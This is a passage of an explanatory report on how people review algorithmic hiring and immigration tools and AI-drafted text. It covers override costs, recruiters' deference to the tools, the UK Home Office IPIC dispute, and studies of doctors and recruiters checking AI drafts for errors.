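Mollick also writes that recruiters with the better tool did not improve over time, while those with the weaker tool did. Dell'Acqua's comparison of the first and second halves of the main task doesn't show this. Adding his estimates to the average for recruiters without a tool suggests that accuracy rose by about three points in both groups. It rose by a similar amount among recruiters who had no tool.

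Collins also questions what caused the differences between the groups. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% tool read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The descriptions differed in other small ways too. Recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the accuracy. If so, an employer could get more careful review by describing the same tool more modestly. Collins suspects the accuracy result would not replicate, but he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

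Collins mainly objects that recruiters lowered the accuracy of the better tool, which would have been right 85% of the time on its own but was right only 74% of the time when a recruiter made the final decision. Recruiters with the weaker tool barely improved on its 75% accuracy. He concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay attention.

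### HR professionals who knew that the tool was biased

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct for a tool's bias when they know about it. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from HR and half from banking.

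The researchers first asked members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The HR professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to "hire". They saw each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers made similar choices about loans.

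About a third of the participants had no tool. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" tool that used both. The generic tool strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured.

The warning did not prevent discrimination. Participants without a tool tended to favour women. With the generic tool, they discriminated against women and against Italian applicants. With the fair tool, they no longer favoured women but were still biased about nationality.

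Participants nonetheless often went against the tool's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Following every recommendation would have earned most of them significantly more money than their own choices did. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

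People followed the tool's advice to a similar and fairly low degree whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness. The short version of the findings could suggest that people followed both kinds of tool blindly. In it, the EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the research centre that ran the study, writes that people are "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind.

A tool can influence people who often ignore it, because its bias always pushes in the same direction. If it shifts a few choices in every hundred towards men, the effect adds up over many vacancies, even if the people choosing regularly disagree with it. Their disagreements don't cancel the bias unless they specifically counter it. In this experiment, participants overrode the tool partly to favour the kinds of applicants they already preferred.

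Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the tool's, had turned out well. Recruiters likewise almost never see how the people they turn down later perform.

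Participants chose between two short lists of characteristics instead of reading CVs, and the work they were hiring for, adding up numbers, is unlike most jobs. They also questioned which characteristics the researchers had included and how the tool presented its advice. The experiment is better evidence of the direction of the tool's influence than of how large it would be in real recruitment.

### Evidence from a working recruitment agency

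In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters during their ordinary work and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their data come from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people for a typical vacancy. Since 2023, a tool has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates before they start searching. They can use the list or skip it.

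The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. They compared the share of available women whom recruiters contacted with the share of available men. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of being contacted, and a ratio of 0.7 means a woman's chance was 70% of a man's.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| Tool's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
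| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, people from the tool's list | 0.79 |
| – of these, people from the recruiters' own later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters chose when to look at the list, based partly on how difficult the vacancy seemed and on its industry. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore reflect the kinds of vacancies involved. A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. In the 37,070 cases where recruiters looked at the list, the people they picked from it had a ratio of 0.79, while automatically contacting the tool's top recommendations would have given a ratio of 0.71.

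Human selection made the tool's output more balanced, but recruiters may not have noticed its bias. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from them, so they may have judged the CVs differently from the tool in a way that happened to favour women more. The ratio also counts everyone whose CV was available, including people unsuitable for the vacancy, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers eventually hired. The study therefore can't show how many of the tool's wrong recommendations recruiters caught.

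The ratio also varied widely between occupations. Among people recruiters contacted, women had less than half men's chances in property service, but more than twice men's chances in medical secretarial work. Women were at a disadvantage in about 85% of the job categories.

The hidden names may partly explain why these recruiters reduced a bias while the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues copied one. The task may also matter. A Jobindex recruiter who contacts 23 people from a list of 100 has to judge which candidates to contact, whereas a recruiter with a queue of recommended rejections can accept them all without judging any candidate.

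In busy periods, Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy. Kaya and Bogers consider this a plausible reason why the ratios varied so much from month to month, but they did not test it. Comparing busy and quiet months in data like these would be one of the most direct ways to find out how workload affects recruiters.

### When following the tool is the right choice

People who override a tool often make its decisions worse, although the discussion so far has assumed they might improve them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced job tests for low-skilled service work. They found that, among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average.

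In an earlier draft, Hoffman and colleagues judged hires by how long they stayed in the job. They estimated that introducing the tests increased the length of stay by about 15%, and concluded that managers made exceptions because they were biased rather than because they knew more than the test showed. This is stronger evidence than a simulated task because it comes from real hiring decisions.

This result has limits as a guide to reviewing rejections. How long someone stays in a job is only one measure of a good hire, and a firm can observe it only for people it hired. The data record a short stay when a manager wrongly made an exception, but nothing when a manager followed the test and turned down an excellent applicant. The result is also an average, so some of the exceptions were probably good ones.

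Still, it is a strong reason not to treat overrides as a sign of good review. In the worked case, suppose the reviewer examines all 1,800 recommended rejections and judges each applicant correctly 72% of the time, about as often as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did without a tool. The reviewer would advance 52 of the 72 applicants the tool was wrong to reject. But they would also advance about 484 applicants it was right to reject, or about nine unsuitable applicants for every suitable one.

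Suppose another reviewer overrides only 80 recommendations, 50 of which are real mistakes by the tool. The two reviewers have similar catch rates, 72% and 69%, but their override rates are 30% and 4%. An employer who wanted more overrides would prefer the first reviewer, even though the second does nearly as much for wrongly rejected applicants and creates far less unnecessary work.

The first reviewer may still be useful. Turning down a good applicant may hurt an employer more than giving an unsuitable one a second look, so some unnecessary overrides are worth accepting. How many depends on what happens after an override. A large company might be able to afford another 484 short phone calls, but almost certainly not another 484 interviews. An employer therefore needs to know both how many of the tool's mistakes its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they change. To measure either,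 it needs some cases where it already knows the right answer.

A person is most likely to improve on a tool when they have information it lacks. The experiments mostly removed this advantage. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their tools and participants the same information about applicants, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw only a few facts from the survey data the programmers used to build the tools. A real recruiter may know that a foreign certificate is equivalent to the one in the job advert, or can ring the applicant to ask about a gap in their CV. Collins's argument for removing people is strongest when the reviewer has no more information than the software and no time to get more.

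Dell'Acqua's argument also depends on having a right answer to compare decisions with. He had scores from a maths assessment, but most employers have nothing similar for the people they turn down, so they may not know whether their tool is right 85% of the time.

A tool's measured accuracy is not enough to determine whether a reviewer should follow it. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring task, the generic tool was right in about 91% of cases in the researchers' tests, compared with 85% for the fair one, partly because it used gender and nationality. A reviewer who overrode the generic tool to avoid discriminating could have made the decisions less accurate and still done what the employer wanted. To count how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch, an employer first has to decide whether "wrong" means only a poor prediction of performance or also includes a discriminatory decision.

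## How do the accept and override buttons shape the decision?

A reviewer who spots a mistake still has to override the recommendation, which may take more work than accepting it. Suppose accepting takes one click, while overriding opens a form that takes 90 seconds to fill in. If the reviewer has 20 seconds per file, each override uses up the time for four or five other applications.

An interface is asymmetric when accepting an output and overriding it differ in time, effort or the risk of having to answer for the choice later.

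### What makes one button cheaper

Extra clicks are the simplest obstacle to overriding. The accept button may sit next to each name in a list, while the override button is inside the applicant's file or on a second screen that loads slowly. If an override requires a written reason, the reviewer has to put a hunch into words and take the time to type it. If it requires a second signature, the reviewer has to wait for another person, who may refuse.

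Noting an override on the reviewer's record takes no time, but it can still discourage reviewers from overriding. If a reviewer overrides a rejection and the applicant does badly at interview, the hiring manager can see who let that person through. A colleague who accepted the same rejection would have nothing to explain, even if the applicant was excellent.

An employer can also influence the decision by making it easier to accept a recommendation than to override it. If "turn down" is already selected, a reviewer who presses "next" accepts that recommendation. A bulk action accepts a whole page of recommendations at once, much as Cigna's doctors signed off on denials in batches. To override one recommendation in a batch of 50, a reviewer must first find it, which means reading files that the bulk button would have let them skip.

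Showing the score before the file may make the reviewer less likely to think the tool is wrong, though it doesn't make overriding slower. A reviewer who sees "weak match" first has no answer of their own to defend, unlike the participants in the face-matching experiment, who answered before they saw the software's result. But that experiment didn't compare the two orders, so it can't show how much the order matters.

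### When is an override worth the trouble?

A simple model shows how these costs can change a decision. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the tool is wrong about an applicant. Correcting a wrong output is worth b to the reviewer, and changing a right one loses them d. The extra cost of overriding, compared with accepting, is c. The reviewer overrides when the expected gain is greater than the extra cost:

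p·b − (1 − p)·d > c

Solving for p gives the threshold above which the reviewer overrides:

p > (c + d) / (b + d)

Suppose a reviewer would spend up to five minutes to correct a mistake they were sure about, and the same to avoid overriding a correct recommendation. If overriding takes no more effort than accepting, they override whenever they think the tool is more likely wrong than right. With a 90-second form for overrides, they override only when they think the chance that the tool is wrong is above 65%.

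| Extra cost of overriding | How sure the reviewer must be that the tool is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | More than 50% |
| 15 seconds | More than 52.5% |
| 90 seconds | More than 65% |
| 3 minutes | More than 80% |
| 5 minutes | Never overrides, even when certain |

In the worked case, 4% of the recommended rejections are wrong, so a reviewer needs strong evidence from a file to reach any of these thresholds. To raise the probability that a rejection is wrong from 4% to 50%, the evidence must be 24 times as common among wrongly rejected applicants as among correctly rejected ones. To reach 65%, it must be about 45 times as common.

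Suppose 80 of the 1,800 files mention a foreign licence that the tool failed to recognise. The tool wrongly rejected 48 of these applicants, but the other 32 are unsuitable for reasons that are hard to see in the file. A reviewer who notices the licence and knows roughly how often it matters would put the chance of a mistake at 60%. Without a form, they override all 80 recommendations and recover 48 of the 72 wrongly rejected applicants. With the 90-second form, they accept all 80 and recover none of those 48.

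The fall is this sudden only because the reviewer treats all 80 files alike. Real estimates would vary between applicants, so a form would probably stop some of the overrides rather than all. But the reviewer in this example accepted the tool's recommendation even though they had read the file, noticed the licence and thought the tool was probably wrong.

The employer might well prefer the 80 overrides. If losing a suitable applicant is 10 times as bad for the employer as making an unnecessary phone call, the employer gains from an override whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 9%. The reviewer's threshold of 65% is far higher because the reviewer has to fill in the form, while most of the benefit goes to the employer and the applicant.

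### Why the same form matters more in a long queue

A form has less effect on a reviewer who cares more about the outcome. If a reviewer puts both b and d at 3,000 seconds instead of 300, the 90-second form raises the threshold only from 50% to 51.5%. A reviewer who gets no credit for correcting a mistake might put b at 100 seconds and leave d at 300. The threshold is then 75% without the form and 97.5% with it.

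A longer queue can have a similar effect, because it makes each second more valuable and the reviewer is willing to spend fewer of them on any one applicant. If a second becomes twice as valuable, b and d both fall from 300 to 150, and the 90-second form raises the threshold to 80% instead of 65%. If a second becomes four times as valuable, the reviewer never overrides. Without the form, the threshold stays at 50% however long the queue is. A form that did little harm when the employer tested it in a quiet month could therefore stop most overrides in a busy one.

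Filling in forms also leaves less time for reading. If the reviewer in the worked case found and overrode all 72 wrong rejections, the forms would take 1.8 of the 10 hours. The average time for each file would fall from 20 seconds to 16.4.

This loss is much smaller for a reviewer who finds fewer mistakes. Someone who reads 200 files for three minutes each will find about eight wrong rejections. The eight forms take 12 minutes, enough time to read four more files. But the reviewer in the earlier example, who judged 72% of applicants correctly and made 536 overrides, would need 13.4 hours for the forms alone. Unless overrides are common, a form probably does more harm by discouraging them than by using up reading time.

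Requiring a second signature can raise or lower the threshold for overriding. Suppose that requesting one takes 90 seconds and the second person approves half of all requests, whether or not they are justified. The reviewer does the same work for half the expected gain, so the threshold rises to 80%. If the second person instead approves every justified override and blocks every mistaken one, the reviewer no longer has to worry about being wrong, and the threshold falls to 30%, lower than with the form alone. The reviewer can then send doubtful cases to the second person, but someone has to find time to check them.

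Reviewers do not carry out these calculations, and all the values of b and d are invented. The model explains why a small burden could matter, but only data from real reviewers could show how large the effect is.

### The dispute over the Home Office's IPIC tool

Campaigners and the UK government disagree about whether the design of one immigration enforcement tool pushes staff to accept its recommendations. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration action staff should consider next. IPIC applies rules to find suitable cases, and managers can narrow the results to match their priorities. Staff then accept the recommendation if the action is appropriate, or reject it if not. Rejecting a recommendation is equivalent to overriding a screening tool.

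During a freedom-of-information dispute, before the current complaint, the Home Office said it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject (ICO, *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to add it to the main casework system.

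Encouragement and the absence of targets may make staff less worried about how a manager will view a rejection, but they do not change how long a rejection takes. The extra step in the casework system could even make accepting slower than rejecting, if the same person has to do both. In the model, c would then be negative. If accepting took 90 seconds longer than rejecting, a reviewer with b and d at 300 would override whenever they thought the chance of a mistake was above 35%.

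But the extra step could also make people less careful. Staff who believe that accepting only moves a case along may expect someone else to catch any mistake later, and so see less value in correcting it now. The Home Office says IPIC recommends only which cases to prioritise, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns on data and surveillance, says IPIC's recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal and denial of services.

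In November 2024, The Justice Gap's *Migrants' rights campaigners call for end to use of 'robo-caseworker' AI tool* reported Privacy International's concern that officials would rubber-stamp recommendations from the Home Office's IPIC tool. The charity argued that rubber-stamping was "so much easier" than looking at a recommendation critically and rejecting it. On 18 August 2025, it complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second Home Office tool. Its case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that the guidance they receive is unclear and inconsistent.

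The case page does not describe the nudges. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor at the law firm Duncan Lewis, which contributed evidence to the complaint, said in a Privacy International press release that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. This suggests that staff can accept at least some recommendations without writing an explanation, which puts pressure on their choice only if rejecting one requires more writing.

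Outsiders cannot easily check how the screens work, because the Home Office released IPIC's user guides with parts blacked out. It argued that the missing details would help people evade immigration controls, and the ICO agreed that the department could withhold them. The ICO also accepted the department's description of IPIC as a tool that only makes recommendations. But it was ruling only on what the Home Office had to publish, so it did not decide whether staff reviewed those recommendations properly.

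The second tool in the complaint, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), helps staff decide whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It produces a "harm score" that determines the minimum time someone must wear the tag. Privacy International says that staff seem only to enter information and check whether this period has ended. If that is right, they cannot override the score, even when they think it is wrong. Staff used EMRT in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Home Office figures in Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

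Computer Weekly reported in August 2025 that the ICO was investigating, but quoted no statement from the regulator. Privacy International's case page still listed no outcome at the end of May 2026. In October 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group criticised the Home Office's use of AI, including IPIC, according to *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, a UA.News summary of a report in The Guardian. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions.

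The public summaries of the complaint do not report how often staff reject IPIC's recommendations. Even a low rate would not show that the buttons caused it.

### What happened when border staff could report mistakes

Another Home Office system, Helios, provides better evidence that a poor process can hide mistakes. The department introduced it in October 2024 to check people at the border. Helios did not ask staff to accept or override recommendations, so it is only a partial comparison with hiring. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original data.

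The Home Office had not set up a dedicated way to report mistakes in people's records. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, the department also told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it virtually impossible to provide the information needed to correct a record. From 2 to 11 October 2024, staff sent 87 requests to the team that had corrected records in the old system, but that team could no longer change them. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported mistakes because they did not know how.

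The department later introduced a temporary reporting system. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

The 87 requests cover only 10 days, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. But the number of reports in those first days would have been a very misleading measure of the system's accuracy. The later reports don't look careless either, since about three-quarters of them identified a record that needed to be removed, if each removal came from a separate report.

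### What a low override rate can mean

Reviewers may rarely override the tool because it is good, because overriding is too much trouble, or because they defer to it. Suppose they override 18 of 1,800 recommended rejections, or 1%. The table gives an invented example of each explanation.

| Explanation | Wrong rejections by the tool | Mistakes the reviewer recognises | Overrides that correct a mistake | Catch rate |
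|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool | 18 | 18 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Costly override | 72 | 54 | 18 of 18 | 25% |
| Deference | 72 | About 1 | About 1 of 18 | About 1% |

The override rate is the same in all three cases. Checking whether the overrides were justified would expose the deferential reviewer but would not distinguish between the first two cases. A burdensome form discourages the most doubtful overrides first, so the few that remain may all be correct. The employer would see 18 correct overrides but not the other 36 mistakes that the reviewer recognised and left alone.

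Removing the override form would help an employer tell the three reviewers apart. The first would have no mistakes left to correct, the second would start correcting more of them, and the third would still not recognise them. The employer would also need to check the additional overrides, because making it easier to override could lead to careless decisions.

In the hiring experiments described earlier, Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the Joint Research Centre's HR professionals often went against their tools, which suggests that deference is not inevitable. In those tasks, disagreeing was probably about as easy as agreeing. We can't predict from these results what recruiters would do at work, where tools, workloads and employers' expectations differ. But the results make it risky to assume that an override rate of 1% simply reflects how much people trust software.

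The explanations can also reinforce each other. If a form keeps the override rate at 1%, an employer might conclude that the tool is right 99% of the time and tell its reviewers so. Dell'Acqua's results suggest that recruiters review less carefully when they believe a tool is more accurate. Reviewers who used to notice mistakes but found them too much trouble to correct might eventually stop looking for them.

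### The case for compulsory reasons

Some overrides should be difficult, because the studies by Hoffman and colleagues and the Joint Research Centre suggest that people sometimes override out of bias. A recruiter who has to explain why an applicant deserves an exception may notice that they have no good reason, or decide not to risk writing down a bad one.

The model supports this argument when a reviewer has too little to lose from a mistaken override. Suppose nobody checks overrides and the reviewer doesn't mind sending unsuitable people to interview, so that d is 0. Without a form, the reviewer will override on the slightest suspicion. A 90-second form raises their threshold to 30%, which may save the hiring manager many pointless interviews.

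The time spent typing an explanation is a crude filter, though, because it is the same for good and bad overrides. It mainly deters recruiters who are unsure, and a prejudiced recruiter may be very sure. The explanation itself can be a better filter if somebody reads it. "Has the required licence, issued abroad" is quick to write and easy to check, while a colleague is likely to question "seems a better fit". Expecting a colleague to read the explanation therefore gives a recruiter more reason to avoid an arbitrary override than a well-founded one.

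Reviewers' reasons can also help the employer fix the tool. An override without a reason shows that someone disagreed, but not what the tool misread. Helios had a similar problem when staff could not include the personal details needed to correct a record. If several reviewers write that the tool missed the same foreign licence, the employer can correct the rule and reopen the other applications it affected.

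These arguments apply to accepting as well as overriding. A recruiter can reject someone for an arbitrary reason by accepting the tool's recommendation, and the applicant usually loses more from that than the employer loses from an unnecessary second look. But requiring reasons for both choices would be difficult in a long queue. In the worked case, a reviewer who overrode only the 72 wrong recommendations would still accept 1,728. At 20 seconds each, explaining those acceptances would take 9.6 of the 10 hours. The reviewer would have almost no time left to read the applications and a strong incentive to paste the same sentence into each form.

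## What changes when the reviewer approves written feedback instead of a score?

A reviewer who disagrees with a "weak match" label only has to change the label, but a paragraph about the same applicant might contain six statements, one of them false, and the reviewer has to find that one before deciding what to do about it. The same is true of AI-drafted interview summaries, rejection notes, feedback to applicants and staff performance reviews.

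The harm a false statement does depends on when someone reads it. Hiring managers read an interview summary before they decide, so a mistake in it can lead them to reject a good applicant. A rejection note goes out after the decision, so correcting it usually doesn't change the outcome. But a false reason may lead the applicant to work on the wrong thing before applying elsewhere, and it could also cause legal trouble where employers must give reasons.

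### A rejection note with one invented reason

Suppose someone has a 30-minute video interview to lead a customer support team and doesn't get the job. Software drafts this note for a recruiter to approve:

> Thank you for speaking to us on 4 June about the team leader role. We liked your account of how you train new staff. However, the role requires two years' experience managing people, and you have 18 months. You also told us you would rather not work weekends.

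The first three sentences are true, but the software made up the last one. Nobody mentioned weekends in the interview. The false sentence reads like the others, so the recruiter can catch it only by comparing the note with other records. The times below are rough estimates.

| Statement | What the recruiter must open | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interview on 4 June for the team leader role | Calendar entry | 10 seconds |
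| Account of training new staff | Interview transcript | 40 seconds |
| Two years required, 18 months held | Job criteria and CV | 40 seconds |
| Would rather not work weekends | Application form, and the transcript again | 60 seconds |

The four checks take two and a half minutes per note, while sending a note without them takes one click, or about two seconds. For 60 people turned down after interviews, a reviewer would need two and a half hours to do the checks, compared with two minutes to send the notes without them.

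Even the 60 seconds for the last sentence may be too little. One passage in the transcript is enough to confirm a true statement, but a search for "weekend" that finds nothing doesn't prove a statement false, because the applicant might have said that they look after their children when school is closed. To be certain, the recruiter would have to read the whole transcript of about 4,500 words, which would take 19 minutes at an ordinary reading speed. A more practical rule is to delete any reason that the recruiter can't quickly find support for.

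*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, describes a very similar mistake that doctors found. An AI-written summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. According to the full record, the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. The increase was real, so a reviewer who checked only the dose would have approved the sentence.

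### Mistakes that careful reading doesn't reveal

A reviewer who checks every sentence still won't see what the software left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but nothing in a draft points to an important case that is missing. The lawyer can find it only by redoing the research the software was supposed to do.

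Suppose the interviewers' main concern was a poor answer about handling complaints, and the software left it out of the rejection note. The recruiter would discover the omission only by reading the interviewers' own notes, which none of the checks in the table require.

AI may leave out information more often than it invents it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 doctors gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but the inaccuracies they reported more often involved missing or confusing information than invented information. The doctors could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true number may be higher.

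Sometimes the reviewer can't see the source. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written descriptions of videos. One draft mentioned chili sauce, which the software had taken from the video's YouTube description. The editing screen did not show the YouTube description, so the editors could not check the detail against it. A recruiter would have the same problem if the software used an old application or email that the approval screen did not show.

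Human writers sometimes reveal their uncertainty in a vague or clumsy sentence. AI-written text is fluent whether or not it is correct, as *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out. This fluency may make people more likely to defer to software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

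In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), academics editing abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written ones than in human-written ones. When they didn't know who had written the text, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI-written abstracts. But those abstracts may have needed less work.

People can also follow bad advice when it contains no written explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The time needed to check written text is therefore a stronger reason for concern than its fluency.

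### How AI summaries reach hiring managers

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiters and found that they often passed along AI-written text with little checking. The recruiters worked across eight industries and had one to 27 years of experience. In interviews lasting about an hour, the researchers asked them to reconstruct their most recent hire.

One recruiter records and transcribes his interviews, asks a chatbot to summarise the applicant's answers, and puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. He said people very rarely reviewed the transcripts. Another tells a bot which experience to summarise and copies the result onto the applicant's scorecard. A third said that with AI summaries, she doesn't have to do anything more to process an interview.

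A recruiter who conducted the interview may remember enough to notice an obvious mistake in the summary, but a hiring manager who wasn't there has only the summary unless they open the transcript. Each may also assume the other has checked the summary.

Recruiters described what can happen when nobody reviews AI-written text. A director of recruitment said his team had used an AI-written scoring rubric without reviewing it. The rubric included an item that did not belong and that the interviewers had not asked about, which led to inappropriate candidate rankings. The team missed the item because it was seventh, in the middle of the list. Other recruiters had embarrassed themselves by sending AI-written messages without reading them.

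Recruiters noticed that colleagues closed cases faster, and they also felt pressure from their employers to use AI. One said her company had made using AI to be more productive a goal for the following year. Surati and colleagues present this pressure mainly as a reason recruiters adopt AI, rather than a direct cause of skipped checks. But agency recruiters also described colleagues "cutting corners" with AI to meet their targets, for example by using it to improve applicants' CVs before sending them to employers.

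The same pressure probably also reduces checking, since a recruiter who spends two hours comparing summaries with transcripts closes no cases in that time. Surati and colleagues' interviews with recruiters can't show how large this effect is, because the recruiters were describing their own past work and the researchers did not compare the summaries with the transcripts to count the mistakes.

### Doctors reviewing drafts with planted errors

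The nearest experiment comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to fictitious patients. Four of the replies contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. The other two missed signs of a possible blood clot and a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child.

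At least 65% of the doctors missed any given error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies without edits.

These figures also imply that, for each error, at least four of the 20 doctors edited the faulty reply but left the error in it. At least 65% missed the error and no more than 45% sent the reply unedited, so at least 20% must have changed something else. An employer who counted every edited draft as a successful review would make the same mistake as one who counted every override as a correction.

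After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed that the drafts were safe to use.

The errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, and the doctors might have missed a larger share if errors had been as rare as in the worked case. But they may also have taken less care because no real patient would receive the replies. Medical Economics reports no comparison with doctors who wrote their own replies, so its figures don't show whether the drafts led doctors to make more errors.

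### Accept, edit or discard

A reviewer can edit a draft they dislike or write a new one. Either takes longer than accepting it, like the override form in the previous section. In the rejection note, deleting the sentence about weekends might take 10 seconds, while writing a new note might take three minutes. But a reviewer can also make a quick edit to the tone or length without checking any facts.

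*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI-written comments on students' short answers. The 117 teachers sent 78% of the comments unchanged, and 57 of the teachers never edited any. When teachers edited a comment, they usually shortened it, from 48 words to 41 on average, and kept most of its meaning.

Some edits corrected the substance. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct answer with a comment that the answer was generic and incomplete. But Borchers and colleagues did not measure how many comments were wrong, so the 78% is as hard to interpret as a low override rate.

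The teachers had an advantage over many recruiters. They had to mark each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the software drafted a comment, so they had already formed a view of the answer. A recruiter who approves a rejection note a week after the interview may remember little of what the applicant said.

Doctors using drafts in their ordinary work appear to be more selective than those in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, doctors and other staff seldom used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. Time savings were inconsistent, although many staff felt their workload was lighter.

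*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) measured the time directly at UC San Diego Health, comparing 52 doctors who volunteered to receive drafts with 70 who did not, across 10,679 replies. Each volunteer could choose "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

When drafts were available, doctors spent about 22% longer reading before they began a reply. For the first group to receive drafts, the median rose from 26 seconds to 31. The time they spent writing did not change significantly, and their replies were 18% longer. Doctors may have spent some of the extra reading time checking the draft, but they probably needed some of it just to read a second text.

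In one published example, the draft raised the possibility of an X-ray for a patient's elbow pain. The doctor kept only the opening sentence about the patient's knee and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury. Such knowledge makes review worthwhile, but the doctor replaced most of the draft and so probably saved little time.

By default, the system added a line to replies saying that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the automatically generated text, so the line isn't evidence of how carefully the doctor read the draft.

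Drafts can create work even when nobody uses them. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

A larger study from Dartmouth is weaker evidence about time. It used a tool that measures how closely AI-written replies match what doctors would write, and applied it to 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. Differences in wording suggest that a doctor would have more to edit, but the tool doesn't measure how long the editing would take.

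Doctors' freedom to ignore a draft may explain much of the contrast between the simulation and real clinics. A doctor who writes a reply from scratch doesn't need to find the draft's errors. Recruiters may be less likely to write their own feedback, because many employers send rejected applicants none. For those employers, the alternative to an AI-written note is often no feedback.

### Applicant feedback and performance reviews

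Some employers have no reviewer for written feedback. *Zara* (Yazdani, Mahajan and Ansari, 2025) describes a system at the recruitment company micro1, where all three authors work. The software interviews applicants and emails feedback to unsuccessful ones who ask for it. Recruiters review the assessments of promising candidates, but the paper describes no step in which a person approves the feedback sent to unsuccessful applicants.

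Over three days, the company recorded 4,820 unsuccessful interviews, and 10.7% of those applicants, about 516, requested feedback. A reviewer who spent two and a half minutes checking each message would need 21.5 hours.

The software's instructions also limit what the feedback can explain. They require "sugar-coated" language and forbid comments on soft skills and communication, although the interview also assesses interpersonal skills. An applicant who did badly because of poor communication would not learn this from the feedback, even if every sentence was accurate. Yazdani and colleagues report how many people asked for feedback and how applicants rated the interviews, but not how often the feedback was correct.

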